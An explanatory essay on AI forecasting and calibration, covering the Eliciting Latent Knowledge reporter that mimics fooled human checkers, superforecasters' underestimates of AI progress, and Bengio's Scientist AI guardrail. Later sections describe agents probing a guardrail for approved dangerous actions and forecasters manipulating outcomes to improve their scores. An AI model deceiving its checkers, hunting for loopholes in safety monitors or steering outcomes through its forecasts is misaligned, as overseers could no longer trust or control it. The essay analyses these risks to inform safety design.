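A model could mention that a trend might break and still forecast badly. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. Telling the models that a series showed Covid-19 cases in a named country restored the more capable models' advantage. The same kind of hint did not help with hyperinflation, although the models could identify nearly all the episodes when Merrill and colleagues asked about them directly.

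None of this showed up on yes-or-no questions about the same simulated games, where more capable models did better. On a question such as whether the treasury will be larger than it is now, a forecaster loses no more points for expecting a trillion coins than for expecting a few extra. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill and colleagues work, planned to add questions about quantities to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

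The link with capability is not settled. In the later *ForecastBench-Sim*, which used newer models and different questions, more capable models forecast FreeCiv quantities better at every horizon. The measles results may be compatible, although one paper finds upper estimates that are too low and the other finds that overly high estimates hurt accuracy. Most forecasts could have been too low while a few were far too high, and those few would dominate the average error.

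#### Long-range forecasts by people

At least one record of human forecasting spans decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range. This is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, because it suggests that a short-range record contains some information about long-range accuracy. But the researchers chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Nobody has a comparable record for novel technologies or for risks to humanity.

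### Forecasts that begin with "if"

People making decisions mostly want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Records of scored forecasts contain few such questions. If they don't take the action, the question can't be scored, and if they do, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates a further complication with an American election. A forecaster asked whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win may correctly say that it probably will, because a bad economy would help them win. This is a good *conditional* forecast, but it doesn't tell a voter whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy, which is a *causal* question.

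According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

Testers can score both kinds of question in simulated worlds, because they can restart the same world with one thing changed. In the FreeCiv test, Lee and colleagues asked each model for a probability, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. None of the 24 models beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. But no model beat this baseline on ordinary FreeCiv questions of middling probability either, and the models had not seen the other games, so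 it is more informative to compare each model with itself. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate after the models learned the fact. Where the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but across all the questions they moved them by an average of 17 percentage points, when the replays justified only 7.

The models did better with vaccines. Lee and colleagues described an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received an effective vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccination. That baseline was easy to beat, and even without vaccination only seven of 24 models beat the textbook equations for an epidemic. Still, the contrast with FreeCiv fits the argument about mechanisms. Models were trained on a lot of text about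 how vaccines slow an epidemic, and the simulated disease works the same way, whereas they have to work out the link between two events in one particular game from scratch.

### Two reporters with the same score

The problem is hardest for facts that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and its internal model of the vault may contain much more information than the pictures. People therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to read that internal model and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for agreeing with the answers of a human who has examined the evidence carefully.

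This training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* reports what the system's internal model implies about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person looking at the evidence would conclude. The two give the same answer wherever the human checker is right. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

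As in the battery warehouse example, cases are missing from the record, but here they are missing for a systematic reason. The two reporters give different answers exactly where people are mistaken, so checking more questions of the kind people can check will never distinguish them. If the reporters give probabilities, both can be perfectly calibrated on the entire record. When people are fooled while checking, the simulator gets the better score.

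Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and looked for a case in which each would fail. A preference for simple reporters may favour the simulator once the system is large enough. The translator has to connect the system's concepts to ours, which gets more complicated as the system grows, while the simulator needs only a model of a human, which stays the same size. A limit on computing time might help, because the system has already worked out where the diamond is, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. But if the system uses concepts very unlike ours, the translator could be slower than the simulator.

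Another approach is to give the checker more sensors or help from other AI systems. A tester can then train the reporter on the judgements of someone who sees only the camera, and compare its answers with the reading of a hidden scale under the diamond. This would expose a reporter that imitates the person at the camera, but not one that imitates the tester, who knows about the scale and can be fooled by a thief who leaves a stone of the same weight. Consistency checks have the same problem here as they did with Alice's opinions about films.

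These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if training went as badly as they could imagine, so such a counterexample doesn't show that real systems will become human simulators. Bengio's plan to name unobserved things in ordinary language assumes that they won't. That assumption seems reasonable for diamonds but less so for an AI system's intentions, since the people who wrote the training text were often guessing about those themselves.

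## Why did skilled forecasters underestimate AI progress?

AI progress is the best-documented subject on which people with strong general forecasting records have erred mostly in one direction. Much of the early evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and took 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the main threats to humanity through four stages of forecasting and debate. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

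By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
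| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

However, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score on them is better by about 0.24 per question, but this changes an average over 38 questions by only 0.025. Nobody could have learned from the overall scores which group to ask about AI.

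The averages in the table may overstate the bias. The resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, and if the institute chose these four because their results were surprising, the comparison has the same flaw as scoring forecasts only for disasters that happened.

### What did later forecasts get wrong?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

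Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys with new questions every month or so. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers too. He had expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two questions below.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
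| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

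Todd published this review in October 2026, before most of the deadlines, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. The timing favours finding underestimates, but it doesn't explain the size of the errors, since a score of 94% is far above 32%.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize since 2000. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had done so by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found the solution in about 88 hours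 and that checking the proof by computer took another 17.

Earlier forecasts were no better. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd himself had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed.

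One surprise at 5% doesn't show that the forecasters were miscalibrated, and people remember it because it happened. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether AI would succeed before July 2025. The forecasters' median was 1%, and the answer was no. The 5% forecast is more useful for the reasons forecasters gave at the time, which can be compared with what happened.

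### Which explanations hold up?

#### Base rates

Many panel members with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another is about 4% in a given year, or 2% in the remaining half of 2026. The forecast of 5% was not far above this, although it concerned a problem-solving method that hadn't existed for most of those 25 years.

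Relying on base rates worked well in the 2022 tournament overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that people who practise on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than one thinks, and that this lesson may fail over longer periods. But a general habit of expecting slow change doesn't fit the tournament's results on climate technology, where the superforecasters expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was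 $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the real amount. The experts were further off on both questions.

A more specific fault is extrapolating on the wrong scale. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Starting from 4%, a forecaster who adds two points at each step will predict 6% at the first step and 12% at the fourth, while one who doubles the score each time will predict 8% and 64%. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one.

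#### Few precedents

Forecasters had some experience of AI to learn from, though not much. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH a year later would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited this result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

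Forecasters could also learn from the mistake. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that he made his own forecasts for 2023 after seeing how badly the first ones had done. The actual result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and at the 66th for MMLU, both fairly close to his median. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. A lack of precedents therefore doesn't explain why superforecasters were so low on the same benchmarks in the same year.

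It is a better explanation for the Millennium Prize forecast. The evidence in the summer of 2026 was also mixed. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) described new results that challenged AI's promise on this kind of problem. In July, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved another problem, about a century old. A forecaster who gave 5% in June had less reason to go higher than one who gave 5% in August.

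#### Slow updating

In the 2022 tournament, for example, the superforecasters updated slowly. That July, a Google model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, at about that time, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% by 2024. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. Steinhardt suspects that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

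In its survey of April and May 2026, the panel asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model could then manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. AI's task length had doubled in under three weeks, while the forecasters had expected it to slightly more than double in eight months.

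Forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability were slow too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey from February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute reported probable parity that July. Superforecasters came closest this time, so they are not always the slowest group. (Several had also warned that the test's design would make an early AI win easier and less meaningful.)

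Forecasters sometimes seemed slow to update because they lacked information. One participant in the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU scores because they already knew GPT-4's unpublished result. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model, and began trying only on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. No outsider could have known this in June, and OpenAI itself can't have known much. Early access to new models may be one reason company leaders' forecasts were the most accurate, though they also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

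#### Question wording

Some low forecasts were reasonable answers to strict questions. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, so many panel members considered 2027 almost impossible, although the question asked about a solution, not the prize. They also disagreed about how much help from AI counts as substantial. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and its median forecast was December 2035. A forecaster could have expected a computer-checked proof in 2026 and still given a later date.

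*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by another Metaculus user, isinlor (2020), didn't specify a date. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the next solution would come from AI. Many of them evidently thought that AI could do it, so their main error was about timing. The wording of the benchmark questions affected the size of the forecasters' error but not its direction, so it can't explain why they underestimated progress. Under Steinhardt's rules, which banned calculators, the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% soon afterwards.

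### Who expected too much?

Company leaders made the best-known overestimates of AI progress. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and judged four wrong, three of them by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

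This is compatible with Todd's verdict that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, though it sounds worse. The ledger includes only the most prominent predictions, each graded as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that comes true decades late. According to the institute's panel report, the head of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, within "a year or year and a half". A competitor solved one after about 20 months. His prediction was a miss, but it was far closer than the AI researchers' median of 2054.

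People who follow AI closely did not make the same errors as the superforecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
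| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Skilled outsiders could therefore have avoided their errors, at least when forecasting a year ahead.

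Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panel member expects the economic effects to be slow because each city has its own regulations and physical obstacles. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

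Expert surveys haven't always erred in one direction either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and finds that they placed six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% ranges. In a later AI forecasting exercise by the computer scientist Carlini, people's 90% ranges for one question were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Such overconfidence produces large misses in both directions, and when progress is fast, the underestimates become visible first.

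### How many separate mistakes were there?

Counting every wrong benchmark forecast as a separate error exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and exams too, and Epoch AI suggests that its benchmarks may all reflect one underlying level of capability. If so, a forecaster who misjudges how fast that level rises will misjudge progress on every benchmark that depends on it.

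The four results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but much less strongly if the results were linked than if they were independent. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four together was 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 3 in 100,000, and the experts' was about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But if any progress fast enough for Olympiad gold would also have brought the other three results, the probability of all four is just the probability of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

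The forecasters' assumptions suggest that such a shared error did occur. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of what drives progress. The superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4 to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91%. Over three years, spending would multiply by at most 1.4 at the superforecasters' rates and by 2.4 to 7 at Epoch AI's. The superforecasters also assumed slower improvement in training methods. The experts' spending forecasts were hardly higher, at 5.7 to 19.5% a year, which is consistent with their benchmark forecasts also being too low.

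One bad assumption in 2022 can't explain all the underestimates. Forecasters were too low in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and by the later dates they could see the earlier results. In Todd's account, they made a new mistake in 2025 by doubting that the recent acceleration would last. There seem to have been perhaps three partly separate errors, which is far fewer than the number of missed questions but too many to dismiss as a single piece of bad luck.

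### What does this mean for other subjects and for forecasts of catastrophe?

Almost none of the geopolitical questions in the superforecasters' record concerned how quickly spending on AI training would grow, and a careful forecaster who assumes the wrong growth rate will still get the wrong answer. AI forecasters that match the superforecasters' accuracy may share their weaknesses, since Alexander reports that both groups underestimated the chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved. A strong general record is a reason to take someone's forecast on a new subject seriously, but a few resolved questions on that subject can be better evidence than hundreds on others.

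Underestimating AI progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament allowed a rough check, because the same people forecast both short-term questions and the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between people's short-term accuracy and their forecasts of each long-term risk it examined.

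This is weak evidence that no link exists. Participants answered only a few dozen resolved questions, so luck strongly affected who looked accurate, and such random error pushes a correlation towards zero. The check also compares accuracy with people's opinions about extinction, so it cannot show whose opinions are right.

Benchmark results bear on only part of a catastrophe forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extremely capable AI by 2040, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, which makes 1% overall. Faster progress might persuade them to raise the 20% to 60%, which would raise the overall risk to 3% if nothing else changed. But the 5% depends on how such systems behave, who controls them and how well safeguards work, and a gold medal in mathematics is very little evidence about any of these. The respondents in Epoch AI's survey forecast benchmarks well, and three quarters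 of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't confirm their forecasts of those outcomes.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute plans to examine whether people whose forecasts are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from people whose forecasts aren't.

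## Can calibrated probabilities support a safety guardrail?

The superforecasters had excellent general records but still underestimated AI progress. A guardrail with an excellent general record could likewise be wrong about the few actions it most needs to block. Bengio and colleagues base their case for Scientist AI on how developers would train the predictor, rather than on a forecasting record. They argue about how far that training could leave its answers from the ideal ones.

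### Two gaps

More computation narrows the gap between the predictor's answer Q and the posterior P<sub>n</sub>, but narrowing the gap between P<sub>n</sub> and the real probability P* requires better data or a better prior.

The two predictors of battery fires both calculated exactly, but their different priors gave risks of 3.9% and 15.5%. A guardrail that blocks risks above 10% would approve the warehouse based on the first estimate and block it based on the second.

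The theorems concern the first gap. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor towards the posterior P<sub>n</sub> and also use P<sub>n</sub> to define danger. They count a predictor as dangerous if, under P<sub>n</sub>, deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p).) Suppose P<sub>n</sub> gives a 0.01% chance of disaster to an action that actually causes disaster half the time. A predictor that reports 0.01% is honest, and approving the action does not make the predictor dangerous under this definition.

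The theorems do not cover whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They also do not cover unintentional, uncoordinated errors from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The framework assumes that the prior gives some weight to a correct causal model and that the data become increasingly informative. With unlimited data, these assumptions should bring the posterior closer to the truth, but they guarantee nothing about any particular dataset.

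Scoring resolved questions tests both gaps at once, because it compares Q with real outcomes. A bad score therefore can't show whether the developers need more computation or better data.

### What does epistemic caution guarantee?

A guardrail does most damage when it is confident and wrong, so Bengio and colleagues define *epistemic caution*, a property that concerns only confident answers. For a small number ρ, the predictor fails on a query if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.002, for example, an answer below 0.1% is a failure if the posterior is above 0.2%. The predictor has epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of queries it fails on in use shrinks to zero as training continues.

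In every failure, the distance between the answer and the posterior is more than ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor converges to the posterior over the deployment distribution, meaning that the share of queries where the two are more than a tiny distance apart shrinks to zero. The share of failures must therefore shrink to zero too.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the predictor is close to the posterior on almost every query it receives in use. Such a predictor will seldom be overconfident on those queries. Users want to know whether training gets it that close, and Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the remaining error to future work. Experiments in which calibration deteriorated on distorted images or in other languages are a reason not to assume that training does.

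When the target probability is near zero, an answer can be close to it and still understate the risk a hundredfold, as with multicalibration. Under the assumption, enough training would eventually remove this error too, but nobody knows how much is enough.

Bengio and colleagues caution that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, just as a well-established scientific theory can fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions. The published summary of Bengio's 2025 talk is less guarded. It says people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, but the formal result supports trusting only most of its confident answers.

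### What happens when an agent searches for the errors?

Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that each of a million actions would cause serious harm, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimate is 0.1% or more. A thousand of the actions are dangerous, each with a 50% posterior probability of causing serious harm. The predictor's estimates match the posterior for all but 100 of these dangerous actions, which it gives a probability of 0.01%.

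The failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the posterior is correct, the errors worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.000025. But the guardrail approves all 100 actions, and about 50 of them would cause serious harm if all were carried out.

An agent that picked actions at random would choose one of the 100 dangerous actions that the guardrail permits once in 10,000 picks. But agents don't pick at random. Suppose the thousand dangerous actions are also the most profitable, as frauds might be, and the agent takes the most profitable action permitted. The guardrail blocks 900 of them, so the agent chooses one of the remaining 100 every time, even if it doesn't know that the guardrail makes errors or intend to exploit them.

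An agent that intended to get past the guardrail could keep trying. If each dangerous action has a one-in-ten chance of approval, an agent that proposes 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. It might do better by learning what the approved ones have in common. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

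Epistemic caution covers an agent's queries in principle, because its definition includes any queries that arise in use. But the convergence assumption would then have to hold for queries that the agent chooses because the predictor gets them wrong. The definition also keeps the mix of queries fixed while training improves the predictor, whereas an agent would switch to queries that the predictor still got wrong.

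### Is it enough that dangerous errors must be coordinated?

Bengio and colleagues mainly reply that the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need the predictor to approve 100 harmful turns with each user. Suppose that 1% of the predictors with a given training loss would make any particular one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

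The safety theorem turns this idea into a bound. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

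Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Bengio and colleagues also say that the theorem does not assume independent errors and that the 1% figure is only illustrative.

However, it matters a great deal whether the errors are independent. A single false assumption, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 errors together, much as one wrong growth rate can spoil forecasts of several AI benchmarks. Ignorance could also produce errors together. Scientist AI's guardrail compares the risk of harm if the system acts with the risk if it doesn't, so if a predictor assigned the same risk to both, the guardrail would find no added risk and approve every action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of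 how rare harmful errors are can fail if those errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely without much effect on the training loss.

The reply is strongest against the danger it was written for, a predictor that has acquired a hidden goal, because such a predictor would have to coordinate its own errors. The reply is much weaker against search, because the agent can then combine the errors it needs. This works even if the 100 errors in the example are random and serve no purpose. For some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, the agent may need only one error.

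#### Margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues also recommend conservative margins. If the predictor's answers are nearly always within δ of the posterior, the guardrail can add δ to each answer before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1% and a δ of 0.05 percentage points, it would block every action with an answer of 0.05% or more. With a δ of 0.1 points, it would block everything, since even an answer of zero would reach the threshold. So a margin is practical here only if the predictor's error is nearly always below 0.1 percentage points. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover the few queries with larger errors, and the 100 dangerous actions are among them.

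They also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. This would help if the predictor's uncertainty were visible, but an answer of 0.01% looks confident. The guardrail needs a separate sign that an answer may be wrong, and Bengio and colleagues suggest developing an explicit estimator of the predictor's error. One possible sign is a large gap between the network's immediate answer and the answer it reaches by averaging over possible explanations, since the design can produce both. In Potash's experiment with invented records, large gaps of this general kind accompanied large errors, but answers without a gap were often wrong too.

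The analysis also assumes that abstaining is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need separate treatment. A guardrail that stops a hospital's system from adjusting a ventilator could kill the patient.

Even a guardrail that makes no errors can approve too many risky actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that a guardrail using the posterior itself would keep the total risk of a deployment acceptable. They suggest a risk budget, in which each approval uses up part of a fixed allowance.

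*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer of protection that should work alongside "independent verification and operational controls". One such control would stop an agent after a few blocked proposals. In the example, an agent limited to three attempts would get a dangerous action through 27% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent allowed twenty. A second check would help to the extent that its errors differed from those of the first.

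### Why not train the guardrail on what happens next?

Observing outcomes and training the predictor on them could reveal the 100 errors, but it can also reward the predictor for steering those outcomes if its answers affect them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly to make sure of it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly contained AI can affect the world through its answers.

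Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers take into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

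p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The table combines this formula with the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Published forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts are honest, in the sense that they are still right after publication, but none of them gets the best Brier score. A forecaster who wants the best score will announce that a bank run is certain. This is false, but announcing it makes a run almost certain. The forecaster benefits because the Brier score is lowest when the outcome is predictable, and a panic is more predictable than a nervous market.

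Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points away from the honest one. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in Chan's model. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like if the forecaster's influence is limited, but they prove that their method can't do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

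Sometimes no accurate forecast exists because acting on the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and its absence always allows one, every forecast is wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores still don't reliably reward correct forecasts, because the two forecasts influence which policy the government chooses, and only the forecast for that policy is scored.

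Similarly, developers can score a guardrail only on the actions it approves. A guardrail trained for the best average score on those actions could do well by blocking every action whose result is hard to predict.

#### What does Scientist AI's ban allow?

Bengio and colleagues forbid training feedback that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. The ban includes choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors after deployment, which a developer who wanted the best calibration record would naturally do.

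Developers may still measure calibration on the fixed training data. They may also record what happened after deployment as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later training run. The record of a missed disaster can therefore help train the next predictor, but it can't correct the current one.

The delay removes the direct reward for steering outcomes, but the forecasts still influence them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to honest forecasts. In the bank example, however, a forecaster who moved each forecast to the latest frequency of runs would drift to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both end points are honest forecasts, but the one at 90% is disastrous for the bank. Developers also select by outcomes when they retire a predictor with a poor record, although one decision per version creates far less selection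 pressure than millions of training updates.

In Scientist AI, software outside the predictor would choose which forecast to publish. It would use the predictor to estimate what would happen if each possible number were published, then look for one that would still be right. If it found several, it would choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as the least predicted harm, which would favour 10% for the bank. If it found none, it could publish the number that came closest. This separation seems sensible, but it depends on the predictor correctly modelling how people respond to its forecasts, which it has to learn from the fixed data.

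### Can the guardrail use the highest plausible risk instead?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues take a more cautious approach to the second gap. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm could understate the risk if the other members' estimates are too low. Taking the highest estimate can't understate it, because the highest is at least as high as the correct one.

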